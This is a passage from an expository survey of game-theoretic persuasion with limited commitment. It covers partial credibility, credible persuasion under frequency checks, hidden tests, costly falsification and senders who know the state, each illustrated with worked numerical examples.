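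The test also works for longer lists of reforms. Suppose the lawmaker can pass one of five, and the think tank gets 1 from reform 1, 2 from reform 2, and so on. Each reform's benefit to the lawmaker is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, and passing any reform costs him 0.7. If the think tank names whichever of reforms 3, 4 and 5 benefits the lawmaker most, he expects a benefit of 3/4 and passes it. The think tank gets at least 3 whichever reform it names, so the strategy secures 3. Naming the better of reforms 4 and 5 for him would not secure 4, because he would expect a benefit of only 2/3 and pass neither.

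To reach 3 in equilibrium, the think tank names the best of the three reforms four-fifths of the time and otherwise names one of the three at random. The lawmaker's expected benefit falls to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, which leaves him indifferent. He always passes reform 3 when the think tank recommends it, but passes reform 4 only three-quarters of the time and reform 5 three-fifths of the time, so every recommendation is worth 3 to the think tank. If the think tank could commit to naming the best of the three, it would average 4.

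The same test explains why the leader gets only 1 when the central bank has no credibility. The firm's posteriors must average 1/2, so at least one message leaves the firm with a posterior of 1/2 or below, where it invests at most 1.

### Capping the payoff graph

When χ is between 0 and 1, a sender who interferes sends only top messages, which are those that earn the highest payoff available. Any other message can come only from the announced strategy.

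All top messages earn the sender the same payoff, as in cheap talk. If γ is the receiver's average posterior after a top message, that payoff is at most w̄(γ), where w̄ is the quasiconcave envelope of w. The other messages can earn different payoffs, as in Bayesian persuasion, but none can earn more than the top messages, because a sender who interfered would send the better message instead. Their payoffs are therefore capped at w̄(γ). Let C_γ be the concave envelope of the capped payoff function, which at each q is the smaller of w(q) and w̄(γ).

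If the remaining messages occur with probability κ and lead to an average posterior of β, the sender's best payoff is the maximum of

κ C_γ(β) + (1 − κ) w̄(γ)

over all choices of β, γ and κ that meet two conditions:

1. The posteriors average to the prior: κβ + (1 − κ)γ = p.
2. Top messages are frequent enough in every state θ: (1 − κ)γ(θ) ≥ (1 − χ)p(θ).

The second condition holds because a sender who interferes always sends a top message, so a top message must appear in each state with probability at least 1 − χ. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that some equilibrium attains the maximum.

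In the central bank example, the leader wants a strong report to leave the firm's posterior at γ = 3/4. Applied to a bad economy, the second condition becomes (1 − κ)/4 ≥ (1 − χ)/2, so strong reports must appear with probability at least 2(1 − χ). Bayes plausibility limits them to two-thirds of the time, since (2/3) × (3/4) equals the prior of 1/2. Both limits can hold only if χ is at least 2/3, the the value at which the collapse occurs. With full credibility the leader would choose strong reports half the time, which meets the lower limit only when χ is at least 3/4.

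A small change to the formula allows credibility to depend on the state. Lipnowski and colleagues give the example of an autocrat who can influence the media more easily in a rich economy. The second condition then uses a separate χ(θ) for each state, and the results can differ greatly even if average credibility is the same. Suppose the leader always interferes in a good economy and never in a bad one. The best commissioned report is strong a third of the time in a bad economy and weak otherwise, and average investment is 4/3. If the leader instead always interferes in a bad economy and never in a good one, average investment is 1. Interference in a good economy produces strong reports that are true, so it weakens the firm's trust in them much less.

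### When the receiver gains from distrust

The firm gains from lower credibility because a fully credible leader withholds information the firm could use. After a moderate report, the firm is unsure whether the economy is bad and makes the small investment even though it expects no profit. As credibility falls below 3/4, the leader has to replace some moderate reports with weak ones to keep strong reports believable, which lets the firm avoid some losses.

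The prosecutor's case is different because, with full credibility, he already leaves the judge certain of innocence whenever she acquits, so he has no further bad news to reveal. As his credibility falls, his investigation becomes just accurate enough to offset his interference. The judge reaches the correct verdict in 70 out of 100 cases at every level of credibility, including levels where she ignores the report.

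Lipnowski and colleagues generalize this contrast. Call a strategy "show or best" if every message either reveals the state or leads the receiver to the response that gives the sender its highest feasible payoff. The prosecutor's best investigation is show-or-best, but the leader's best report is not. Suppose that, for some prior with only two possible states, the sender strictly prefers another strategy to every show-or-best strategy. Then, unless the receiver's payoffs contain certain coincidental ties, there is a prior for which the receiver does strictly better at one level of credibility than at some higher level.

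This result shows that weakening an institution can help its audience, but gives no reason to think it usually does. In the central bank example, raising credibility from 0.65 to 0.7 benefits both the leader and the firm, while raising it further to 1 benefits the leader but harms the firm.

### Sudden collapses

Lipnowski and colleagues show that, with finitely many states and responses, if the sender's and receiver's interests conflict at all, the sender's best payoff drops suddenly at some prior and some level of credibility, as it does at χ = 2/3. Their interests don't conflict if a receiver who knew the state would always choose the response that gave the sender its highest feasible payoff. In that case the sender can tell the truth, and commitment has no value.

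The drop occurs because the receiver's response changes in steps. To do better than cheap talk, the sender needs enough credibility for a top message to move the receiver's belief past some threshold. At that minimum level of credibility, the sender already gets a sizable gain, and just below it the gain disappears.

Average investment can also collapse when credibility falls just below 1, but only in unusual cases. Suppose the large investment earned the firm 3/4 in a good economy, the same as the small one, and still lost it 1 in a bad economy. The firm would then be willing to invest 2 only if it were certain the economy was good. A fully credible bank could sometimes provide this certainty, and average investment would be 4/3. With any credibility below 1, a leader who interfered would publish the same conclusion in a bad economy, so the firm could never be certain. The cap on the payoff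 graph and average investment would both fall to 1.

The sender's best payoff approaches the full-commitment payoff as χ approaches 1, for every prior, if and only if each state is possible under at least one belief that leads the receiver to the sender's favourite response. Lipnowski and colleagues describe such a sender as receiving "the benefit of the doubt", and show that almost all payoffs meet the condition.

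The result gives no bound on how close to 1 χ has to be. If the large investment earned 0.76 in a good economy instead of 0.75, the firm would make it at any posterior above 0.987. The leader's payoff would then be robust in the formal sense, because any bank with credibility of at least 0.991 would bring average investment of 1.34, the same as a fully credible bank. But if credibility fell below 0.987, average investment would be 1, so an interference rate of less than 1.5 per cent could be enough to remove the leader's entire gain from the report.

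These results also assume that the players reach the sender's favourite equilibrium, which is harder to justify when the sender cannot guarantee its own reports. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that, for almost all receiver payoffs, the sender gets close to the full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium when χ is near 1, so the assumption makes little difference there.

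The kind of interference also matters. In Dai and colleagues' model, the sender cannot falsify a result but can secretly run more experiments and disclose only some of the outcomes. The sender cannot get its full-commitment payoff in any equilibrium if the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run, and if the sender would benefit from selective disclosure after its best public experiment.

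### Senders whose preferences depend on the state

The prosecutor, the leader and the think tank each rank the receiver's responses the same way in every state. In 2021, Daehong Min extended the model to senders whose preferences vary with the state. According to Lipnowski and colleagues, he found that greater credibility still never lowers the sender's best payoff.

This is because a more credible sender can imitate a less credible one. Suppose that in an equilibrium with χ = 0.5, the sender announces π and uses σ when interfering. A sender with χ = 0.8 could announce a strategy that follows π five-eighths of the time and σ otherwise, and still use σ when interfering. Overall, π would produce the message with probability 0.8 × 5/8 = 0.5, as before. Each message would have the same meaning and lead to the same response, so the sender would have no new reason to depart from σ.

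The capped envelope does not carry over to Min's setting because it requires that a sender who interferes want the same top messages in every state. If the sender's preferences depend on the state, it may want one message in a good state and another in a bad state, so no single cap applies. Kamenica and Lin note that even when the sender has no credibility, the resulting cheap-talk game can be difficult to solve outside a few special cases.

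One of those cases is Crawford and Sobel's *uniform-quadratic* example. The state θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the response is r, the receiver loses (θ − r)² and the sender loses (θ + b − r)², so the sender wants a response b higher than the receiver does. The receiver's best response is her expectation of θ, which makes her errors average to zero. The sender's expected payoff therefore equals the receiver's minus b². Before the state is known, the two rank strategies in the same order, so a fully credible sender would reveal everything.

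The receiver cannot benefit from distrust in this example if the players reach the equilibrium that both prefer, because greater credibility never lowers the sender's best payoff and the receiver's payoff always exceeds the sender's by b². The firm's gain from a less credible central bank depends on a conflict over how much to reveal, and this example has no such conflict.

According to Lipnowski and colleagues, Min found that both sides do strictly better in the uniform-quadratic example when the sender has some credibility rather than none. He used a result from *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) about messages that sometimes get garbled. A sender can create the same noise by announcing that it will pick messages at random. A random message conveys nothing about the state, but a small probability that the message is random can help both sides.

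Suppose b is 0.1. In the best cheap-talk equilibrium, the sender reveals only whether θ is above or below 0.3, and the receiver's expected loss is 0.0308. Both sides would prefer the sender to distinguish three ranges: below 0.04, from 0.04 to 0.32, and above 0.32. Without noise, the receiver would respond to the lowest range with 0.02 and to the middle range with 0.18. But at θ = 0.04 the sender wants a response of 0.14, which is closer to 0.18, so it would exaggerate.

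Suppose that one time in 126 a random message replaces the one the sender chose. The sender reserves one message for the middle range and one for the top range, and picks at random from all the others when θ is below 0.04. When the receiver sees one of these other messages, there is a 5/6 probability that the sender chose it and a 1/6 probability that it is an accident. She expects θ to be 0.02 if the sender chose it and 0.5 if it is an accident, so she responds with (5 × 0.02 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.1. At θ = 0.04 the sender is now indifferent between the responses 0.1 and 0.18 and no longer gains by exaggerating. The receiver's expected loss falls to 0.03, even though she sometimes acts on an accidental message.

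Blume and colleagues show that a small amount of noise helps both sides for almost every b below 1/2. When b is between 1/4 and 1/2, cheap talk without noise conveys nothing, but noise makes some communication possible.

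## When the receiver can check only part of what the sender did

Employers would soon notice if a university gave every student an A, but they would have more trouble noticing if it gave the same number of As to different students. Lin and Liu (2024), in *Credible Persuasion*, study the case where the receiver sees how often the sender uses each message, but not how the sender matches messages to states. The sender announces a strategy and can then secretly switch to any other strategy that sends each message just as often. They call the announced strategy *credible* if no such switch would benefit the sender, given how the receiver responds to each message. This is unrelated to credibility in the earlier sense, χ.

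### Swapping cars and swapping students

In their first example, 30 per cent of a used-car seller's cars are good. Buyers gain 1 from a good car and lose 1 from a bad one, so they buy if a car is at least 50 per cent likely to be good. The price is fixed, and any sale is worth 2 to the seller. An unsold car is worth 1 to her if it is good and nothing if it is bad.

With full commitment, her best strategy matches the prosecutor's. Out of 100 cars, she passes and sells 60, made up of all 30 good ones and 30 bad ones, and keeps the other 40 bad ones, for an average payoff of 1.2. But if buyers can check only that 60 per cent of cars pass, she can secretly fail all 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones. If buyers still bought those 60, her average payoff would rise to 1.5, because 30 of the 40 cars she kept would be good. Buyers who understand her motives will expect this and refuse to buy.

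No other strategy avoids the problem. If buyers bought after some message, at least half the cars with that message would have to be good. Since only 30 per cent of all cars are good, buyers would have to be turning down other, mostly bad cars. The seller could then swap a good car she was about to sell with a bad car she was about to keep, and gain 1 each time. The only stable outcome is that nobody buys a car, which gives her an average payoff of 0.3.

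Now suppose a school grades 100 students, of whom 30 are able, and employers hire a student if the probability of ability is at least 0.5. The school's payoff is 2 for placing an able student, 1 for placing a less able one and 0 for a student who isn't hired. Its best strategy under full commitment also passes 60 students. This time, swapping the grades of an able student who passes and a less able one who fails would lower the school's payoff by 1. Employers who can only count the passes can therefore rely on the grades.

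Buyers want good cars and employers want able students. The school also gains more from placing able students than less able ones, but the seller gains less from selling good cars than bad ones.

### Cycles of swaps

For two states θ₁ and θ₂ that currently lead to responses r₁ and r₂, a swap is unprofitable if

v(r₁, θ₁) + v(r₂, θ₂) ≥ v(r₂, θ₁) + v(r₁, θ₂).

For the school, where an able student is hired and a less able one is not, the inequality is 2 + 0 ≥ 0 + 1, which is true. For the seller, it is 2 + 0 ≥ 1 + 2, which is false.

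Checking pairs is not always enough. Suppose a school places three kinds of student in three kinds of job, arranged in a circle. The school gains 1 by moving a student to the next job and loses 2 by moving a student to the previous one. Any swap of two students moves one forward and one back, so the school loses 1. But if three students, one of each kind, all move forward, the school gains 3 and each job still has as many students as before.

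Lin and Liu prove that an outcome can arise from a credible strategy if and only if it meets the obedience constraint and no cycle of swaps would benefit the sender. Checking cycles is enough because any reshuffle that keeps the number of each message the same can be broken down into cycles, or approximated by them.

If the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, reshuffling messages across states while keeping their frequencies fixed gains the sender nothing, because each response still occurs just as often, so every strategy is credible. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, so a judge who could check only that 60 per cent of reports say "guilty" could still convict on them. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* derives the same kind of restriction on the sender from a receiver who monitors message frequencies over repeated play.

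This result is fragile, because such a sender is indifferent between sorting cases honestly and dishonestly. If the car seller valued an unsold good car at 0.01 instead of 1, she would care almost as little about the state as the prosecutor does. But she would still gain 0.01 from each swap, so buyers could trust none of her labels.

### More responses and free prices

When the receiver has only two responses, and both sides gain more from the higher response in the higher state, Lin and Liu show that the sender can get its full-commitment payoff with a credible strategy. With more responses, this condition does not guarantee that result. In one example, the good state has probability 0.6 and the receiver chooses among four responses, moving up to the next when the posterior probability of the good state reaches 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The second response gives the sender 0.75 in either state.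 The third gives it 1 in the good state and 0.5 in the bad one. The first and fourth give it at most 0.

Without information, the receiver chooses the third response and the sender gets 0.8. With full commitment, the sender would produce posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4 and get 0.8375. But both messages would occur in both states, so the sender could gain 0.5 by secretly swapping a good case that gets the second response with a bad case that gets the third. This temptation disappears only if at most one message is sent in both states. Any other message would reveal the state and lead to a response worth 0 to the sender, so the sender does better by revealing nothing.

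Lin and Liu also apply their condition to a market where buyers compete on price. Suppose half of a seller's cars are good. A good car is worth 0.8 to her and 0.9 to buyers, and a bad one is worth 0.2 to her and 0.3 to buyers. Without information, buyers would pay at most 0.6 for a car picked at random, so she would keep the good cars and sell the bad ones for 0.3. With full commitment, she would label every car honestly and sell them all. But if buyers can check only how many cars get each label, she can swap the labels on a good car and a bad one, then sell the bad car for 0.9 and keep the good one. The two cars are then worth 1.7 to her, instead of the 1.2 she would get from honest labels. In markets like this, no credible strategy earns the seller more than the best she could get by revealing nothing.

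The model assumes that the sender will not change how often it sends each message. Lin and Liu justify this with a game in which the sender may choose any strategy and the receiver sees the resulting frequencies. If the frequencies are unexpected, the receiver can assume that the messages mean nothing. This deters the sender from deviating as long as its equilibrium payoff is at least what it would get by revealing nothing. A real seller also has a finite stock, in which the share of good cars varies by chance. Requiring the sender to meet a fixed quota for each message gives nearly the same results in large samples, provided each side strictly prefers to do what the strategy requires.

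### Tests that nobody sees

Some senders cannot falsify evidence but can gather it in private and disclose only what helps them. Dai and colleagues point to drug companies, which sometimes conceal or delay trial results that the law requires them to report. They cite a count in which about 41 per cent of the 4,209 trials due to report in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026), the sender learns how many tests it can run, designs them, sees the results and discloses whichever ones it chooses. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender can run, only how likely each number is. Disclosed results are genuine, and the receiver can see what kind of test produced them.

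In the simplest example, a new product is good with probability 1/2, and a buyer adopts it if that probability is at least 3/4. With full commitment, the seller would use a test that every good product and a third of bad ones pass, and the buyer would adopt two-thirds of the time. Suppose instead that the seller can run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. If she repeated the full-commitment test and disclosed any pass she got, half of all bad products would yield at least one pass. A product with a disclosed pass would then be good with probability only 2/3, so the buyer would not adopt it.

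The seller can solve this by using a harder test, which only a fifth of bad products pass. If the buyer knew she had tested only once, a pass would put the probability that the product is good at 5/6. But she may have tested several times, so a third of bad products get at least one pass, and the buyer's posterior after seeing a pass is exactly 3/4. He adopts as often as he would under full commitment. The seller has no reason to switch to an easier test, because the buyer rejects the product if she discloses nothing or a result from any other test.

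Arieli and Stewart show that the sender can always get the full-commitment payoff in some equilibrium if two conditions hold:

1. The sender can always run at least one test.
2. The receiver has a *punishing response*. It must be optimal for the receiver at some belief and, in every state, no better for the sender than any response that the full-commitment strategy leads to.

If the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, the second condition always holds, because the receiver can use the worst response in the full-commitment strategy as the punishment.

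In some of these equilibria, the receiver has to draw the opposite conclusion from the one a result would normally support. For example, suppose two states, A and B, are equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver to lean towards the true state without becoming too sure of it. The sender does best when the receiver's posterior probability of A is either 1/3 or 2/3. The receiver knows that the sender has three tests. The sender uses one to learn the state and never discloses its result. The other two are copies of a noisy test that is correct only 42 per cent of the time. The sender discloses a correct result from these two if there is one, which happens two-thirds of the time. A receiver who sees "A" therefore believes A with probability 2/3, although the same result from a single, honestly reported noisy test would be evidence for B.

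The sender can get less than it would with full commitment if no response by the receiver punishes it in both states. Suppose the two states are equally likely and the receiver has two responses, choosing the second if the good state has probability at least 2/3. The first response always gives the sender 1. The second gives it about 0.72 in the good state and 1.72 in the bad one, so neither response punishes it in both states. With full commitment, the sender would get 1.0375. Now suppose it can run either one or two hidden tests, with equal probability. In any equilibrium with the full-commitment outcome, the receiver would have to choose the first response after silence, so a sender with one test could get at least 1. A sender with two could use the extra test to learn the state and stay silent whenever the state is good, which would give it at least 1.14. The average would be at least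 1.07, which is more than 1.0375, so no such equilibrium exists.

The first condition also matters, because a sender who cannot run any tests has to be silent. Arieli and Stewart find that a sender whose payoff does not depend on the state can get the full-commitment payoff only if, in every state, the probability that the full-commitment strategy leads to the sender's least preferred of the responses it uses is at least the probability of having no test. In the central bank example, the leader's best report leads to the smaller investment at least a quarter of the time, whatever the state of the economy. If the leader relied on hidden studies instead, he could still get his full-commitment payoff as long as the chance of having no study was at most 1/4. But the product seller's full-commitment strategy never leads to the rejection of a good product, so even a small chance that she has a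 good product and no test keeps her below the full-commitment payoff.

### A public test followed by hidden ones

In Dai and colleagues' model, the sender commits to a public first test and may then be able to run hidden ones. The receiver always sees the result of the first test. The sender seems to have more commitment than in Arieli and Stewart's model, yet Dai and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion.

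The earlier example with three responses, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender, shows why. At a prior of 0.2 that the state is good, the sender's best test sometimes leaves the receiver with a posterior of 1/3, and she chooses the response worth 2. A sender with a hidden test could then learn the state and disclose it only if it was good, and the receiver would choose the response worth 3. If the receiver expects this and half of all senders can run the hidden test, her posterior after silence falls from 1/3 to 1/5, and she chooses the response worth 0.

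The prosecutor faces no such temptation. The judge convicts after a "guilty" report, so proof of guilt would gain him nothing, and after the other report she knows that the defendant is innocent. Dai and colleagues generalise the contrast to settings where the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's response and higher states move the receiver towards responses the sender prefers. Such a sender can get its full-commitment payoff for every distribution of hidden tests if and only if its best public test never produces a posterior at which it would get a better response by proving one of the states still possible.

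The problem depends on the receiver's uncertainty about the number of hidden tests. If she knew that the sender could run exactly three more, the sender could run three uninformative ones and disclose them all, proving that it had hidden nothing.

A little uncertainty about whether the sender can run a hidden test may not hurt the sender. Suppose the receiver has four responses, worth 0, 2, 3 and 3.5 to the sender, and moves from one to the next when the posterior probability of the good state reaches 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The prior is 3/8, the public test is uninformative, and two-thirds of senders can run one hidden test. Their test is always favourable in the good state and favourable three-fifths of the time in the bad state, and they disclose only favourable results. The receiver's posterior is 1/2 after a favourable result. It is 1/4 after silence, because some silent senders had no test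 and may well be in the good state. These posteriors are the best possible for the sender, whose expected payoff is 2.5, the same as under full commitment.

This breaks down when many different numbers of tests are reasonably likely. A sender with one more test than another can copy the other's strategy and use the extra test to prove the good state when that raises its payoff. If senders came close to the full-commitment payoff on average, enough of these gains would push the payoff of senders with the most tests above the game's maximum. If the receiver is nearly certain of the number, some equilibrium gives the sender nearly its full-commitment payoff, but the parties may not play that equilibrium. If there is no upper limit on the number of tests, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, because the receiver treats any incomplete disclosure as a sign of the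 worst state the evidence allows. In the three-response example, full disclosure would give the sender 0.6 instead of 1.2.

### Whether the receiver must believe proof

The two papers disagree about the three-response example mainly because they allow the receiver different beliefs after an unexpected disclosure.

| Assumption or result | Arieli and Stewart | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Hidden unless the sender discloses it | Public |
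| Hidden tests | At least one, all designed in advance | Possibly none, designed one after another |
| Sender's payoff | May depend on the state | Depends only on the response |
| Unexpected proof of a state | The receiver may disbelieve it | The receiver must believe it |
| Full-commitment payoff | Available in some equilibrium if there is a punishing response | May be out of reach if the sender could gain by proving more |

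Arieli and Stewart's definition of equilibrium lets the receiver believe anything after a surprise. In their main result, a sender who unexpectedly proved that the state was good could therefore still get the response worth 0, and this threat stops the sender from using a hidden test to prove the good state. Dai and colleagues rule the threat out, which is the more reasonable assumption where conclusive proof exists, because nothing the sender might be hiding could overturn that proof.

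Arieli and Stewart also analyse their model under the stricter requirement that the receiver assign zero probability to any state the evidence rules out. The sender can then get the full-commitment payoff if the receiver has a suitable punishment for every set of states the evidence might leave possible. This condition is equivalent to Dai and colleagues' when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state. Both papers therefore conclude that hidden tests need not lower the prosecutor's payoff.

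If no test could rule out a state completely, the stricter requirement would have no effect. A receiver could then distrust even a strongly favourable result from an unexpected test, because the sender might be hiding many other results.

### Learning in secret with limited proof

*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) considers a sender who can learn anything in secret but can prove only some of what it learns. Suppose the prior probability of the good state is 1/4. The sender gets 0 if the receiver's posterior is below 0.4, 1 if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and 3 if it is at least 0.8. If the receiver could watch the sender learn, the sender would do best by inducing posteriors of 0 and 0.8, for an average payoff of about 0.94.

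Now suppose the sender learns in secret and can either stay silent or produce a certificate, which is available only if the sender believes the good state has probability at least 0.5. In equilibrium, the receiver assigns the good state a probability of exactly 0.5 after a certificate and 0 after silence, and the sender learns only enough to justify these beliefs. A receiver who inferred 0.8 from a certificate would be mistaken, because the sender could get the certificate more often by choosing a less demanding investigation that leads to a belief of 0.5. The sender's average payoff in equilibrium is 0.5.

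Adding a second certificate, available only when the state is good with probability at least 0.9, raises the sender's payoff to 0.83, because the sender can now prove enough to get the response it most wants. The receiver learns most when the only certificate requires certainty that the state is good. The sender then has no use for partial evidence, so it learns the state fully and reveals it.

### When altering the evidence is costly

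A sender may also be honest because lying is costly. If a false "guilty" report cost the prosecutor more than a conviction was worth to him, he would report his results truthfully and win 60 per cent of cases. Nguyen and Tan (2021), in *Bayesian persuasion with costly messages*, study a sender who commits to a public test, sees the result in private, and bears a cost that depends on both the result and the message. They give conditions under which the sender's preferred equilibrium fully reveals the result. Weak commitment then acts like a communication cost that the sender must weigh when choosing which posteriors to produce. In Guo and Shmaya's *Costly Miscalibration in Communication* (2018), the sender incurs a cost whenever the probabilities a message asserts differ from the true probabilities given that message. If the cost is high enough, some equilibrium gives the sender its full-commitment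 payoff.

Cheating can also happen before the test, as when car makers programmed vehicles to produce lower emissions under test conditions. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study how a regulator should design a test when the manufacturer can secretly falsify its inputs, and find that the best test encourages some falsification.

Suppose a car's margin over the legal standard is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer, and each unit of falsification costs 2. The regulator should approve only cars with an apparent margin of at least 0.5. A car that misses the standard by 0.1 would then need 0.6 units of falsification, which would cost 1.2, so the manufacturer wouldn't falsify. If the regulator required an apparent margin of only 0, the same car could pass at a cost of 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, a car with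 a true margin of 0.2 needs 0.3 units, which cost 0.6, so the manufacturer falsifies and the car passes. All the compliant cars pass, though those with true margins below 0.5 do so by cheating, and all the others fail.

If falsification costs only 0.8 per unit, even the strictest possible requirement, a margin of 1, cannot separate the cars perfectly. A manufacturer whose car misses the standard by 0.1 could pay 0.88 to pass, for a net gain of 0.12. The best test approves such a car 12 per cent of the time when the manufacturer is honest, which is just enough to remove the incentive to cheat. If falsification is free and the regulator cannot detect it, no test provides useful information.

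## When the sender knows the state before committing

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender chooses a strategy before learning the state, so the choice reveals nothing about the state. If the sender already knows the state, the choice is evidence too. For example, a regulator who sets an emissions test does not know which cars comply, but a car maker who designs its own test probably does, so a buyer might wonder why it chose that test. The sender still has to follow the chosen strategy and cannot alter the message it produces.

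### Updating twice

Let c(π | θ) be the probability that a sender in state θ chooses the strategy π. On seeing the choice, the receiver moves from the prior to an *interim belief*,

q(θ | π) = c(π | θ) p(θ) / Σ c(π | θ′) p(θ′).

The message m then moves the interim belief to the posterior:

q(θ | π, m) = π(m | θ) q(θ | π) / Σ π(m | θ′) q(θ′ | π).

Suppose 40 per cent of products are good. Sellers of good products choose a strict test three-quarters of the time, and sellers of bad ones choose it a quarter of the time. The strict test passes 90 per cent of good products and 30 per cent of bad ones. The prior odds that a product is good are 2/3. Seeing that the seller chose the strict test triples the odds to 2, and seeing a pass triples them again to 6, which is a probability of 0.86. After a fail, the probability is 0.22. A buyer who ignored the choice of test would get 0.67 after a pass and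 0.087 after a fail.

If every sender chooses the same strategy, the interim belief equals the prior. Perez-Richet's *Interim Bayesian Persuasion* (2014) shows that, in a model with two types of sender, every equilibrium outcome can arise from such a pooling equilibrium. When all strategies are available, this holds because senders who would have chosen different tests can all choose a single test that reports which one each would have used, along with its result. The choice of strategy then affects the outcome mainly through what the receiver would believe after seeing a strategy that nobody chooses. As with actions that no sender takes, the modeller has to specify that belief, and the results depend heavily on which beliefs the modeller allows.

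### A prosecutor who knows the truth

Suppose the prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty when he chooses the investigation. The strategy that wins him 60 per cent of cases can still be an equilibrium. If the defendant is guilty, it always wins a conviction, so he has no reason to switch. If the defendant is innocent, it wins only 3/7 of the time, but switching would not help if the judge took any unexpected investigation as a sign of innocence. She would then acquit unless the evidence proved guilt, which it cannot do when the defendant is innocent.

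This belief is pessimistic but not arbitrary. A prosecutor with a guilty defendant already gets the best possible outcome, so only a prosecutor with an innocent defendant could gain by changing strategy.

The 60 per cent strategy is one of many equilibria. In Perez-Richet's model, a sender of high or low type wants the receiver's approval, and the receiver wants to approve only the high type. If a fully revealing test is available, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those in which the high type always wins approval. In the prosecutor's case, every guilty defendant is convicted and the share of innocent defendants convicted can be anything from zero to 3/7, so the overall conviction rate can be anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent.

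If the prosecutor's motives changed slightly, so that he cared about the judge's confidence as a tiebreaker after the verdict, he would insist on full proof when he knew the defendant was guilty. The conviction rate would then fall to 30 per cent. An uninformed prosecutor with the same motives would still choose the 60 per cent strategy.

### A leader who knows the economy is good

The central bank's full-commitment report fares worse. Under that report, a leader who knows that the economy is good expects a strong conclusion three-quarters of the time and a moderate one otherwise, for an average investment of 1.75. A fully revealing report would prove that the economy is good and bring an investment of 2. If the firm has to accept proof, the leader will switch to the fully revealing report, whatever the firm infers from the switch itself.

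Any report that survives must therefore always reach a strong conclusion when the economy is good. It can reach one at most a third of the time when the economy is bad, because otherwise the firm's posterior after a strong conclusion would fall below 3/4.

| Report | Investment if the economy is good | Investment if it is bad | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-commitment report | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
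| Best surviving report for the leader | 2 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| Fully revealing report | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

On average, the leader loses from knowing the state before committing, and the firm gains. The best surviving report gives the firm the same mix of messages as a fully revealing report from a bank with credibility of 2/3.

### If the receiver may ignore proof

The full-commitment report fails only because the firm accepts proof it did not expect. Perez-Richet, like Dai and colleagues, requires the receiver to believe conclusive proof even when it is unexpected.

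Koessler and Skreta (2022), in *Informed Information Design*, start from a definition without this requirement. One of their examples has the same payoffs and thresholds as the earlier example with three responses. The prosecutor gets 0 from an acquittal, 2 from a 20-year sentence and 3 from a 30-year sentence. The judge imposes 20 years once the probability of guilt reaches 1/3, and 30 years once it reaches 2/3. When the prior is below 1/3, a prosecutor who knows the defendant is guilty gets 2 from the full-commitment strategy but could get 3 by proving guilt. The strategy is still an equilibrium under their definition, because the judge may take any unexpected investigation as a sign of innocence and disregard its findings. Koessler and Skreta consider it unreasonable for such a prosecutor to settle for 2.

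Koessler and Skreta note that pessimistic beliefs can sustain the full-commitment strategy in other settings too, citing Zapechelnyuk, who compares informed and uninformed senders who rank the receiver's responses in the same order in every state. If the available strategies also satisfy a non-degeneracy condition, an informed sender can attain a Pareto-undominated outcome (one where no alternative would help someone without hurting someone else) if and only if an uninformed sender can. This equivalence concerns which outcomes are possible in equilibrium and does not guarantee that an informed sender would settle on the outcome an uninformed one would choose.

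Another of Koessler and Skreta's examples shows that the shared ranking is essential. It can be told as a story about a smuggler whose goods cross the border in the north with probability 3/4 and in the south otherwise. A guard can search only one crossing. If the guard searches the wrong one, the smuggler gets 3 if the goods are in the north and 1 if they are in the south.

A smuggler who did not yet know the route could commit to a rule for tipping off the guard. Under the best rule, the smuggler says "south" whenever the goods go south and a third of the time when they go north. After a "south" tip, the guard thinks both crossings are equally likely and searches the south. The smuggler gets 0.75 on average, all of it from goods that go north.

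A smuggler who knows the route would abandon this rule. Suppose the smuggler unexpectedly switches to a rule that reveals nothing, and the guard responds by searching the south with probability β. A smuggler with goods in the north gets 3β, which beats the 1 expected under the old rule if β is above 1/3. A smuggler with goods in the south gets 1 − β, which beats 0 if β is below 1. At least one of these conditions always holds, so no belief the guard forms about the switch can deter both smugglers. Full disclosure fails for the same reason. Revealing nothing is an equilibrium, but it earns the smuggler only 0.25 on average.

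### Which deviations the receiver should believe

Koessler and Skreta propose a standard called *interim optimality* to exclude unreasonable beliefs. A strategy fails this standard if, for some alternative strategy and some belief about which types would choose it, every type with positive probability under that belief would strictly gain by switching. They prove that an interim-optimal strategy always exists and is always an equilibrium.

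With a prior of 1/6 in the sentencing example, the full-commitment strategy gives the prosecutor a payoff of 2 if the defendant is guilty and 0.8 if not, an average of 1. This strategy is not interim-optimal, because a prosecutor who knows the defendant is guilty would gain from proving guilt. The best interim-optimal strategy gives him 3 if the defendant is guilty and 0.3 if not, an average of 0.75.

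Interim optimality is stronger than a rule that receivers must accept proof. Suppose the judge would order an execution if she were nearly certain of guilt, and the prosecutor values an execution no more than an acquittal, so he gains nothing by proving guilt. The full-commitment strategy still fails, because if an unexpected investigation left the judge believing that guilt had probability 2/3, the prosecutor would get 3 whether or not the defendant was guilty. Interim optimality allows this belief even though the prior is 1/6, because it lets the sender choose any weights on the types that gain. Someone who found that too generous could reject the conclusion that the strategy fails here but accept it in the simpler case.

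When the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's response and never falls as the receiver's belief in the good state rises, the standard requires only that each type get at least what it would get from full disclosure. With only two possible responses, as in the original prosecutor example, the full-commitment strategy always meets this requirement.

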